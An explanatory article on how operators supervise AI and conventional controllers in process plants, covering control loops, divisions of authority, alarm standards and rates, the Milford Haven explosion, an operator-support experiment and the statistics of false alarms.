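# Human oversight of AI process control: alarms, explanations and operator expertise

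## How an industrial process is controlled and what the operator does

In human oversight of AI process control, people in a control room supervise learned software that runs the valves, pumps and heaters of chemical plants, refineries, gas plants and power systems. Most of these plants belong to the process industries, which *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021) describes as industries that turn materials, rather than parts, into products by following a recipe or formula. Examples include oil and gas, paper, cement and food.

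Industrial plants have long used automatic control, always under human supervision. The *AI controller* is newer. It is a learned system that chooses control actions for a process rather than only advising on them. The *operator* is the person in a control room who supervises a running process and can intervene in it. How much an operator can do about a controller's mistake depends on what the controller controls, what other equipment surrounds it, and who makes the final decision on each action.

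### The feedback loop and the layers above it

The example here is an invented cooled reactor that resembles many real ones. A liquid reacts in a tank and gives off heat. Cooling water carries the heat away through a cooler, and an AI controller sets the valve that regulates the water flow. The reactor runs at 80 °C. At 95 °C an alarm alerts the operator, and at 110 °C separate equipment automatically shuts the reactor down. Over the weeks, deposits build up on the walls of the cooler (fouling), so it transfers less and less heat.

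Without AI, the simplest way to hold the reactor at 80 °C is a feedback loop. A sensor measures the temperature. A controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, the value the operator wants, and moves the valve according to the difference. This changes the flow of water and so the temperature, which the sensor then measures again.

Most loops of this kind use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. If e is the temperature minus the setpoint, the controller computes the valve opening u as

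u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

where the three constants are settings that an engineer tunes. The proportional term reacts to the present error: at 82 °C, with Kp at 5% per degree, it opens the valve by 10 percentage points. The integral term adds up past error, so a reactor that sits half a degree too warm for an hour gets steadily more water. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing.

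Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, traces PID control to a 1922 proposal by the engineer Nicolas Minorsky. A PID loop corrects for outside disturbances, such as weather or changing feed, only after they have produced an error, and it normally uses a single measurement. Where one valve affects level, temperature and steam use, separate loops can work against each other. Yokogawa, which sells an alternative, overstates the limitations of PID control when it says the method cannot handle outside disturbances and so leaves manual work for people.

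Model predictive control (MPC) manages several variables at once, using a model of the process and its limits. At each step, the software predicts how the plant would respond to possible sequences of moves, rules out those that break a limit, and selects the one that best meets its objective. It carries out only the first move, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Usually it sends new setpoints to the PID loops, which control the valves. Its weak point is the model. Yokogawa lists sudden vaporisation, large changes in the composition of materials and changes in the machinery among the things that such control adapts to badly. Fouling is one such change in the machinery. A model fitted to a clean cooler will overestimate the effect of a little more cooling water until feedback or an engineer corrects it.

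An AI controller trained by reinforcement learning arrives at its moves by another route. Its developers let a program try out valve moves in a simulator, score each result with a number called the reward, and adjust the program over a great many trials so that the score rises. For the reactor the reward might be

r = −(T − 80)² − c·F

where T is the temperature, F the flow of cooling water, and c a constant that weighs the cost of water against a degree of error. The finished program turns measurements directly into a valve position. MPC does its searching while the plant runs, and each search leaves behind a forecast that an engineer can inspect. The learned controller did most of its searching in training, and in operation it may put out nothing but the move.

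PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) describes how Yokogawa's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), is trained and deployed. Deep learning generates a simulator from two years of process records, the algorithm trains against the simulator, and the resulting model goes to a station at the customer's site. Engineer Live's *AI agency* says FKDPP finds control strategies "without predefined models" and adapts to scenarios outside its training. Both claims are too strong. The simulator is itself a model, with whatever gaps the two years of records had. If the cooler was clean throughout, the controller was never trained on a dirty one. Yokogawa (2025) defines autonomous control AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations only "to a certain extent".

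The *safety instrumented system* is automatic equipment, separate from all these layers, that shuts the process down when it reaches a dangerous limit. In the example reactor, it has its own temperature sensor, logic and valve on the feed line. At 110 °C it cuts off the feed, whatever the AI controller is doing. It is separate so that a broken sensor that misleads the controller does not also disable the shutdown.

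### From steering to supervising

Operators once worked largely at gauges and handwheels, and later at long panels with an instrument for each loop. The distributed control system (DCS) replaced much of this equipment. Networked computers run the loops, and a few people can watch a whole plant on screens. Yokogawa announced CENTUM, which it considers the world's first DCS, on 19 June 1975, according to Gas Processing News' *Yokogawa releases next generation of CENTUM VP integrated production control system* (2025).

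Kotriwala and colleagues, most of them researchers at the automation company ABB, describe the operator's job. A plant's automation system can supply several hundred signals, which operators follow across several process graphics. Operators have to respond quickly, while process engineers usually deal with slower problems of quality and efficiency and have time to think about them. Operators' knowledge also often depends heavily on experience with their particular plant, rather than on the theory that engineers bring.

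Some manual control remained. At the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, operators were still adjusting two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes in 2022, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support. The work was tedious, but it kept operators aware of how the column was responding, which an operator who only supervises has to learn from a screen.

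The supervisor's workload is also uneven, and it is heaviest when the process is hardest to control. Kotriwala and colleagues see a contradiction in today's plants, which run with a high level of autonomy during stable production but have very little automated support during start-ups, shutdowns, transitions and upsets.

What they need at such moments is *situation awareness*, the operator's grasp of the state of the process, what it means and where it is heading. The fouling cooler shows how these can come apart. The heat that a cooler removes is roughly

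Q = U·A·ΔT

where U measures how readily heat passes through the walls, A is their area, and ΔT is the gap between the reactor's temperature and the average temperature of the cooling water. Suppose that the water enters at 20 °C and, with a clean cooler, leaves at 60 °C. It averages 40 °C, and the gap to the reactor is 40 degrees. Now let deposits cut U by 20%. To remove the same heat the gap must widen to 50 degrees, so the water has to average 30 °C and leave at 40 °C. Each litre then carries away half as much heat as before, and the flow must double.

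If the valve started 40% open and flow is proportional to opening, the valve is now 80% open. The first half of that fouling, a 10% loss of U, had opened it only to 51%. At a 23% loss, the valve is fully open and the controller can't increase the flow any further, though the temperature has stayed at 80 °C throughout.

An operator who watches only the temperature sees nothing wrong until shortly before the reactor starts to heat up. An operator with good situation awareness notices that the valve is at 80% (the state), takes this as a sign of a dirty cooler (the meaning), and works out that little cooling is left in reserve (where things are heading). That operator can cut the feed or arrange a cleaning before any alarm. A well-tuned PID loop would hide the fouling just as smoothly as an AI controller. But if an AI controller also moves the valve for other reasons, such as saving water, it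 is harder for the operator to tell whether a change in valve position is routine or a sign of fouling.

### Four divisions of authority

A control system and an operator can share a decision in four ways. Suppose the software in the example plant calculates that the cooling valve should go from 51% to 60%.

| Division of authority | Who moves the valve | What happens if the operator does nothing |
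|---|---|---|
| The system advises | The operator | The valve stays at 51% |
| The system acts after approval | The system, once the operator accepts | The valve stays at 51% |
| The system acts unless vetoed | The system, when a waiting period ends | The valve goes to 60% |
| The system acts and reports | The system, at once | The valve is already at 60% |

The right-hand column matters most for oversight. If the operator is busy, absent or confused, a change waits under advice or approval but goes ahead under a veto. Either default can be unsafe: when a cooler is fouling, the reactor can overheat while a valve change waits for approval, but a wrong change can take effect if the valve moves automatically.

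Systems that advise operators are common in plants today. In November 2026 Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, reported that AI-based models were in live use at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. The models draw on more than a million simulations computed in advance and recommend operating conditions within seconds. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* notes that operators review the recommendations before they adjust anything. Evonik's researchers associate the operator dashboard on one distillation process with a 6% average fall in daily steam use, but this before-and-after comparison cannot by itself separate the effect of the models from other changes. The company is also developing automatic transfer of results to the control system, which would go beyond advising operators.

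Engineers call an arrangement "open loop" when the system only recommends a move, such as adjusting a valve, and a person decides whether to make it. In "closed loop", the system makes the move itself. Evonik and Imubit, a supplier of AI for industrial plants, chose open loop for a pilot in Singapore, and any further step was to depend on a review of the results (Evonik and Imubit, 2026).

In practice, advice and approval can be hard to distinguish. Before ENEOS closed the loop at Yokkaichi, its operators spent six months reviewing settings that the AI proposed and typing the ones they accepted into the DCS. This was formally advice, since the operators made every change, but it was close to approval because the AI had already chosen each value and the operators only had to accept or reject it.

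An off switch also differs from a veto, which applies to one move before it happens. The switch removes the controller altogether, usually after the operator has seen something worrying. Kotriwala and colleagues call it a known problem that operators lose confidence in MPC and turn it off, and they expect much the same to happen with unexplained machine-learning models.

### AI control in 2025 and 2026

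Kotriwala and colleagues wrote in 2021 that machine learning would not close the loop in most cases. The Yokkaichi column became an exception within a year. An FKDPP controller ran it for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Control Global reports this from a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption after almost a year of operation. According to Sakura, the controller has now been in routine use for more than four years, without problems that trace back to the model. The companies say it uses about 40% less steam than manual control.

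The controller works inside rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which are automatic blocks on dangerous actions, remain active, and operators can stop the AI and return to ordinary DCS control. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* includes staff interviews about the same 35 days. One employee recalls several calls from operators who asked whether it was all right to stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

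Nobody took over manually, but those calls show that at least a few people considered it. The operators could stop the controller, yet some of them called a colleague first. This may have been ordinary caution during a trial, and the later years of operation suggest that the controller deserved its chance. But even in a project that went well, having the authority to intervene did not guarantee that operators were ready to use it.

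The larger deployment is at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. In October 2025 Yokogawa announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were directly controlling the acid gas removal unit there. Such a unit uses an amine solution to wash hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of raw gas, then heats the solution with steam to drive off those gases so that it can be reused. Too little amine or steam leaves impurities in the gas, and too much wastes energy. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them section by section in three phases, and connected them to the plant's CENTUM VP control system so that the existing safety functions stayed in force.

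Yokogawa reports 10% to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power, a steadier process and a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention". These were the supplier's initial results, with a detailed evaluation still under way. The announcement does not give the number of remaining interventions or describe the operators' duties. Operators at Fadhili still intervene manually at times, under conditions that the agents presumably handle less well, and with less daily practice than before.

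Suppliers disagree about where AI belongs in the control system. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) introduces a version of CENTUM that supports AI control and AI estimation. ABB's latest system keeps AI-based decision support in a digital environment separate from the core control layer, according to Automation World's *ABB Launches Automation Extended to Modernize Legacy DCS*. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that Honeywell's AI assistant at a TotalEnergies refinery in Texas forecasts problems and leaves the response to the operators. Language models are used mostly for office work. For example, the agents that Emerson (2026) announced on 1 December help engineers with process simulations and planners with refinery schedules.

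Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, writes in POWER that full autonomy is a long-term vision and that human operators must retain final authority. Koch's example is Yggdrasil, a Norwegian oil and gas development due to start production in 2027. Its three platforms will be more than 150 kilometres off the coast, and two of them will normally have nobody on board. The operators will work from a control room in Stavanger and will know the equipment almost entirely through what the control system shows them.

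## Alarms: what they are and how many an operator can handle

An operator watching a plant on screens cannot look at every measurement all the time, so the control system has to interrupt when something needs attention. *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes an alarm as an intentional interruption. An alarm helps only if the operator knows how to respond, has time to do so, and isn't already busy with many others.

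### What counts as an alarm

An alarm is an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to an equipment malfunction, process deviation or other abnormal condition that requires a timely response. The International Society of Automation (ISA), an association of automation engineers, uses this definition in its standard ISA-18.2, and the International Electrotechnical Commission uses it in IEC 62682. A message is not an alarm under this definition if it reports a normal condition, calls for no response or goes only to a maintenance engineer.

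Control systems also send operators notifications that are not alarms. An alert points out a condition that the operator can assess when time allows. An event record logs a change, and nobody has to read it at the time. A prompt is a request for an action that is part of normal operation, sometimes including a choice. The cooled reactor, with its AI controller and slowly fouling cooler, could produce alarms and all three of these.

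| Notification | What the operator has to do | How long it can wait | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reactor has reached 95 °C | Cut the feed | Minutes | Alarm |
| The cooling valve is 80% open | Arrange a cleaning | Days | Alert |
| The AI controller has moved the valve from 51% to 52% | Nothing | No limit | Event record |
| The next feed tank is ready | Confirm the changeover | Until the present tank runs low | Prompt |

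The valve at 80% is hard to classify because little cooling is left in reserve. If the cooler loses another three percentage points of its heat transfer, the valve will be fully open. Fouling takes away one point every three days, so that leaves about nine days. The message is very important, but it can wait for the next shift, so it is an alert. If the valve had gone from 51% to 80% in ten minutes, fouling could not be the cause. The cause might be a sudden loss of cooling water, which would justify an alarm. The same measurement can therefore justify either an alert or an alarm, depending on how fast it changes.

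Some messages combine an urgent task with one that can wait. When a pump fails at night, the operator has to start the spare pump within ten minutes, but the repair may wait until morning. The alarm is for starting the spare, and the repair belongs in a work order.

A message that the safety instrumented system has cut the feed is harder to classify because it comes too late to prevent the shutdown. If the procedure requires the operator to check immediately that the feed valve closed, the message is an alarm and the check is the operator's response. Otherwise it is an event record, even if the event is serious. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) covers every alarm that reaches the operator through the control system, including those from safety instrumented systems.

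The 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 is the most recent one listed in the American National Standards Institute's shop. ISA published the first edition in 2009, and its committee used IEC 62682, which first appeared in late 2014, as the starting point for the revision. ISA says the changes include clearer terminology and stronger requirements for the alarm functions that a control system must have. The committee also planned a separate report on alerts, events and prompts, which it first expected in mid-2022 and later, according to ISA, in mid-2023. Guidance on messages that are not alarms has therefore lagged well behind guidance on alarms, although an AI controller that adjusts valves all day can generate far more of these messages than alarms.

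### How long the operator has

*Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), states as a principle that every alarm should have a defined response. The alarm must also come early enough for the operator to carry out that response before the situation gets worse. Engineers can work out whether a given alarm comes early enough.

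The allowable response time is the time between an alarm and the last moment at which the operator's action can still prevent the consequence. If the temperature rises at a steady rate v, it is

t = (T_shutdown − T_alarm) / v − t_process

where t_process is the time that the process takes to respond to the action. In the example reactor the alarm comes at 95 °C and the shutdown at 110 °C. Once the cooling valve is fully open and cooling is exhausted, suppose that the temperature rises by 1.5 °C a minute. It then takes 10 minutes to climb the 15 degrees. The operator's response is to cut the feed, but the material already in the tank goes on reacting, and the temperature stops rising only 3 minutes later. That leaves 7 minutes. Put another way, the operator has to act before the reactor reaches 105.5 °C.

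In those 7 minutes the operator has to notice the alarm, check that it is genuine, work out the cause and carry out the response. Suppose that this takes 5 minutes. If the temperature rises at 1.5 °C a minute, the operator has 2 minutes to spare. At 5 °C a minute, the reactor goes from 95 °C to 110 °C in 3 minutes. The process needs all 3 to respond, so no operator, however skilled, has time to prevent the shutdown after the alarm.

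A lower alarm setting gives the operator more time, but it must stay above the reactor's normal temperature of 80 °C. To leave 5 minutes for the operator to act and 3 for the process to respond, the alarm must come 8 minutes before the shutdown. If the temperature rises at 1.5 °C a minute, this requires a setting of 98 °C, so the present setting is good enough. At 2.5 °C a minute, it requires 90 °C, where ordinary fluctuations will set the alarm off more often. At 5 °C a minute, it requires 70 °C, and the alarm would never be off. For a fault that fast, the plant needs automatic protection, or an alarm on something that changes earlier, such as the pressure of the cooling water.

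The formula also tends to overestimate how long the operator has. Reactions that give off heat usually run faster as they get hotter, so the temperature seldom rises at a constant rate. If the rate of rise doubles to 3 °C a minute halfway through the 15 degrees, the full rise takes 7.5 minutes, 5 for the first half and 2.5 for the second. Subtracting the 3 minutes for the process leaves the operator 4.5 minutes instead of 7, which is less than the 5 the response takes.

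### Justifying each alarm

A presentation by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) explains why plants have so many alarms. On panels from the 1970s and earlier, each alarm took up space and engineering time, and somebody had to justify it. Software lets an engineer add one with a mouse click at almost no cost. The old panels also showed everything at once, so operators could recognise a fault by its pattern, whereas a screen shows only part of the process at a time.

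Rationalisation restores the need to justify each alarm. For each one, a team records what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do, how long the operator has, and what priority the alarm deserves. If the team can't name a response, the message is not an alarm. NIH counts such messages among the "bad actors" of an alarm system, along with status messages from normal operation and alarms that chatter (repeat rapidly).

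Teams usually set an alarm's priority with a grid that combines the severity of the consequence with the time available to respond. A lost day of production might get a high priority if the operator has 7 minutes to prevent it and a low one if the operator has 2 hours. The severity depends on whether the team assumes that other protection will work. If the shutdown system works, ignoring the 95 °C alarm only loses production. If the team assumes that the shutdown fails too, the consequence is an overheated reactor, and almost every alarm on the reactor gets a high priority.

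A common target is for about 80% of the alarms that sound to be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. In a student dissertation that analysed alarm data from two companies, Hills found a tendency to assign high priority to five to six times the standard share of alarms on average, which would be 25% to 30% of alarms with a 5% target. When that many alarms are high priority, the rating no longer helps the operator much in choosing what to do first.

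Engineers can also reduce the number of alarms by changing when they sound. A deadband makes an alarm clear at a different value from the one that triggered it. If the reactor's temperature wavers between 94.9 °C and 95.1 °C, an alarm set at 95 °C will turn on and off repeatedly. With a deadband of 2 degrees, it sounds once and stays on until the reactor has cooled to 93 °C.

Alarms can also be suppressed according to the state of the plant. After a shutdown has cut the feed, for example, an alarm for low feed flow is correct but useless to the operator. State-based software detects the shutdown and changes the alarm's setting or priority, or hides the alarm until the reactor runs again. But the software can misidentify the state. If it uses low feed flow to detect a shutdown, it will treat a blocked feed pipe in a running plant as a shutdown and hide the alarm that should reveal the blockage.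 It needs some other sign of the plant's state, such as the signal from the shutdown system itself.

### Benchmarks for alarm rates

The most widely used benchmarks come from EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives its main figures as an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson's table of typical targets, drawn largely from the same guide, is a little looser.

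| Measure, for one operator | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |

A day has 144 ten-minute periods, so 288 alarms a day is two per period, twice the EEMUA average. The 1% target allows an average of about 1.4 bad periods a day. At 5%, the operator spends 72 minutes a day in them.

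An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. IChemE gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of such a rate, and considers the flood over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. So if successive ten-minute periods bring 12, 8, 7 and 4 alarms, the flood lasts through the first three, because the operator is probably still catching up during the second and third.

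Actual rates can be far higher. Human Factors 101 quotes an account of an incident at the oil company Esso, where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift. That is nearly 12 a minute, about as many as Emerson's table allows in an hour.

The workload from a given alarm rate depends on how long each alarm takes to handle. At ten alarms in ten minutes, the operator has one minute for each. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* describes this as possible only for short periods and with simple alarms. If each alarm needs the 5 minutes assumed for the reactor, ten alarms require 50 minutes of work, and even two alarms every ten minutes would keep the operator continuously busy.

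One alarm every ten minutes does not guarantee a prompt response either. Suppose that alarms arrive at random at that average rate, that each takes exactly 5 minutes to handle, and that the operator handles them in order of arrival. The operator is free half the time, but alarms sometimes come close together. By a standard result of queueing theory, an alarm waits an average of 2.5 minutes before the operator gets to it. With the 5 minutes of handling, the average response takes 7.5 minutes, which is longer than the 7 minutes available for the reactor alarm. The operator can meet that limit reliably only by handling the reactor alarm before the others, so a plant needs alarm priorities even when its alarm rate meets the benchmark.

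The benchmarks are round numbers for any plant, and none of them accounts for how much time the operator has to respond to a particular alarm. Because the EEMUA figure is an average, a plant with 144 alarms in a day meets it even if they all arrive within one hour. A plant can also meet every target in the table with alarms that nobody can act on. The figures are useful for spotting a bad alarm system, but a good score is little evidence that the operator could have stopped a given accident.

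### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. An electrical storm had disturbed several units that morning, and the operators were trying to bring them back to normal. One valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not get out, and it eventually reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

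The staff faced what HSE calls a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is 250 per ten minutes, 25 times the threshold for an alarm flood.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the alarms as one of several failings. Maintenance of plant and instruments was inadequate, and the company had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences. The control room graphics gave no overview of the process. The staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

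Alarm overload therefore explains only part of what happened. Five hours is a long allowable response time, and an operator who noticed that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving could have acted early. Noticing this required comparing flows in different places, but the graphics did not make that easy, and a stream of separate alarms left little time for it. A lower alarm rate would have given the operators more time to think, but the false valve reading would still have misled them.

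### An experiment with 92 participants

Accidents can't show what would have happened with a better alarm display. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested different levels of support on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They divided 92 people into four groups of 23 and gave each group one more kind of support than the group before.

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (2024) compared four groups. Group 1 had procedures on paper and an alarm list with every alarm in white. Group 2 had the same paper procedures, but its alarm list showed priorities in yellow, orange and red. Group 3 had the coloured list and read the procedures on a screen. Group 4 had the same displays as Group 3, plus advice from an AI system. The researchers call the difference between Groups 1 and 2 "alarm rationalisation", but the displays they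 describe differ only in colour. The plant had 80 alarms, and in the hardest scenario the number that went off did not differ significantly between these two groups. The experiment therefore tested visible priorities, and can't show what happens when a plant removes its unnecessary alarms.

Every participant worked through three faults in the same order. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly, so the participant also had to slow a pump. In the third, a cooling fault set off an alarm flood. The participant could not repair the fault from the control room and had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a field operator would have fixed it.

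The analysis covered 87 people. Almost everyone succeeded in the first scenario, whatever support they had. The colours had their clearest effect in the third scenario, where group 2 made fewer errors than group 1 (p = 0.034, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time) and kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002). Of the 31 comparisons between these two groups, seven were significant, when one or two would be expected by chance. The colours probably had some effect, but the result on errors is one of the weaker ones.

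Observations from the sessions suggest that the colours helped people see which alarm was critical. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that some people in group 1 followed the wrong procedure because they did not know which alarm was critical, and went back to the right one only after failing. Moving the procedures from paper to a screen, by contrast, shortened the response in the first scenario but brought no significant gain in the third.

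The AI system given to group 4 only advised, and participants made every change themselves. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe how it works. An influence diagram, which experts build from knowledge of the plant and its physics, estimates how probable each possible fault is given the measurements. For each action a, it then computes the expected utility

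EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) · P(h | measurements)

where the sum runs over the possible faults h, and U scores the result of taking action a if h is the true fault. In the cooled reactor, suppose that the probability of failed cooling is 80% and that of a broken temperature sensor 20%. Cutting the feed costs 10 points of lost production either way. Waiting costs 100 points if the cooling has failed and nothing if the sensor is broken. Waiting then has an expected utility of −80 and cutting the feed −10, so the advice is to cut the feed. For some faults, a program trained by reinforcement learning adds a specific setting to aim for. The participant sees a short list of steps, much shorter than the full procedure.

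In the first two scenarios, participants with AI advice reacted and recovered faster than group 3 and had fewer alarms. In the second, they also avoided more of the serious consequences. During the alarm flood in the third scenario, the only significant difference was that they acknowledged more alarms. Abbas and colleagues, who compared 47 participants with and without the advice, reported lower perceived workload and better situation awareness with it. Lower perceived workload has some value, but participants with the advice did not make measurably fewer errors in the scenario where workload was highest.

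Amazu and colleagues ranked all four groups with two statistical models, which give the following probabilities of success.

| Group | Scenario 2, Bayesian network | Scenario 2, logistic regression | Scenario 3, Bayesian network | Scenario 3, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: white alarms, paper | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| 2: coloured priorities, paper | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| 3: coloured priorities, screen | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
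| 4: the same with AI advice | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

For the alarm flood, colours and paper (group 2) come out far ahead in the Bayesian network, while AI advice (group 4) comes first in the logistic regression. Amazu and colleagues conclude from the Bayesian network that simple, familiar tools may work best under pressure, but the evidence for this is thin. The logistic regression gives group membership a single coefficient, as if the groups were points on a scale from 1 to 4, so its estimate can only rise or fall steadily as support increases. This makes it badly suited to detecting that group 2 did best. The Bayesian network can detect it, but with 21 to 23 people in a group, each person accounts for almost five percentage points, and the gap between groups 3 and 4 amounts to about one participant. The researchers also tested only neighbouring groups against each other, so they have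 no direct test of group 2 against group 4. In both models, group 1 did worst, and about half or more of the participants in nearly every group failed to handle the flood.

In both models, the number of alarms was also among the best predictors of failure, while the speed of a participant's first reaction did not predict it. This fits the case for fewer alarms, but failure also causes alarms, because a participant who loses control of the reactor sets off more of them.

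Part of the trouble with the AI advice was how it fitted with everything else on the screen. Several participants did not notice the suggestions at first. Others tried to follow both the advice and the full procedure, saw conflicts between them and gave up on the AI. Some turned to the AI advice only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure. The two sources covered much the same steps in different forms, and participants had no guidance on which to follow when they seemed to disagree.

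Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with a mean age of 25. They watched a short introductory video, then had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures. Amazu and colleagues name the lack of real control room operators as a limitation. It probably affects some results more than others. Experienced operators already know which alarms matter, so colours should help beginners most, and the experiment may exaggerate their benefit. Experienced operators might also notice a conflict between advice and procedure sooner, or distrust the advice from the start. In addition, the alarm flood always came last, when participants were most practised and most tired.

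In that last scenario, a supervisor advised participants to focus only on the reactor alarm. Amazu and colleagues report that none of them did, and that they kept answering other alarms as they came in. A crew that had drilled for this fault might have followed the advice, but the participants had learned about the plant that same day, and every alarm on the list looked like one they were supposed to handle.

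## False alarms and AI predictions of trouble

Even a justified alarm will sometimes sound when nothing is wrong, and operators remember this the next time they hear it. AI tools now try to warn operators before the process crosses any limit. These earlier warnings are based on weaker evidence, so their value depends heavily on how often they are wrong.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

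Suppose an AI model scores the cooled reactor's risk of an upset every ten minutes and warns the operator when the score reaches a threshold. A warning followed by an upset is a hit, an upset with no warning before it is a miss, and a warning with no upset after it is a false alarm.

The scores average 40 in normal running and 70 before an upset. In both cases they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two cases perfectly.

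| Threshold | Upsets detected | Normal periods with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 60 | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| 70 | 50% | 0.13% |

Designers typically choose a low threshold because they assume that a miss costs more than a false alarm, as Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, point out. To reduce both errors at once, a plant needs a better model or better measurements. Signal detection theory measures how well a detector tells the two cases apart with

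d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a rate into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations. Here d′ is 3 in every row of the table, because the average scores lie three standard deviations apart. Moving the threshold leaves it unchanged.

### Deadbands and delays

Many false alarms come from noise in a single measurement. A deadband or a time delay can keep such noise from repeatedly setting off the same alarm, but each has a drawback.

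A deadband does not delay the first warning, which still comes at 95 °C, but it can prevent a later one. With a deadband of 2 degrees, if a reactor cools to 93.5 °C and then heats up again, the alarm never clears, so it does not sound again on the second rise. An operator who has acknowledged the alarm and moved on to something else may not notice that rise.

With a time delay, an alarm sounds only after the measurement has stayed past the limit for a set time. Suppose the system reads the temperature every 10 seconds, and noise pushes one reading in ten over the limit. If the alarm needs three high readings in a row, and the noise in each reading is independent, the chance of a false alarm from any three consecutive readings is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The delay also means that the alarm for a real problem sounds 20 seconds later than it would if one high reading were enough.

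Real noise often lasts longer than one reading, so a plant may need to delay the alarm by minutes, which reduces the allowable response time by the same amount. At 1.5 °C a minute, the reactor's operator has 7 minutes to respond and needs 5, so a 2-minute delay would use up the whole margin. A delay before the alarm clears, rather than before it sounds, also reduces chattering but doesn't postpone the first warning.

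Plants often combine these methods. The alarm system of ICARUS, a liquid-argon physics detector, has deadbands, delays and shelving (which lets an operator temporarily silence an alarm), according to *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025). None of these methods helps much when an accurate measurement reflects a harmless condition, or when a model mistakes an ordinary pattern for the start of an upset.

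### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Take 10,000 ten-minute periods, or about 69 days, of which 10 come just before a real upset. A model that detects 95% of upsets will catch 9.5 of them on average. If it also gives a false alarm in 1% of the other 9,990 periods, that adds about 100 false warnings. The share of warnings that are true, known as the positive predictive value (PPV), is

PPV = p·H / (p·H + (1 − p)·F)

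where p is the share of periods that precede an upset, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate.

| | F = 1% | F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False warnings | 99.9 | 10.0 |
| Missed upsets | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Warnings that are true (PPV) | 9% | 49% |
| Periods judged correctly | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The last row shows why a supplier's claim of 99% accuracy means little. A model that never gave a warning would judge 99.9% of the periods correctly. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one false warning in the 69 days, for nine warnings in ten to be true.

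An engineer could cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% by raising the threshold. But if the scores follow bell curves as before, the detection rate would drop from 95% to about 81%.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, one such model gives fewer than two warnings a day, which is little work. A plant with a hundred of them, each monitoring for a different fault, would produce about 158 a day, more than the average of 144 that EEMUA allows one operator, before counting ordinary alarms.

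Detection rates can also drop sharply outside simulation. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) compared 11 detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On a simulated chemical process, classical methods had a 100% detection rate for six of seven disturbances. On data from a real liquid-sodium facility, detection rates fell unevenly, and neural networks did worst. The disturbances imitated deliberate attacks, so the figures may not apply to ordinary faults. They are still a reason to ask for results from a real plant at a stated false-alarm rate.

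### What unreliable alarms do to operators

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes two kinds of trust in an alarm: *compliance*, the tendency to act when it sounds, and *reliance*, the tendency to take no precautions while it is silent. In principle, false alarms weaken compliance, so that operators respond late or not at all, while misses weaken reliance, and operators check the process less when misses are rare.

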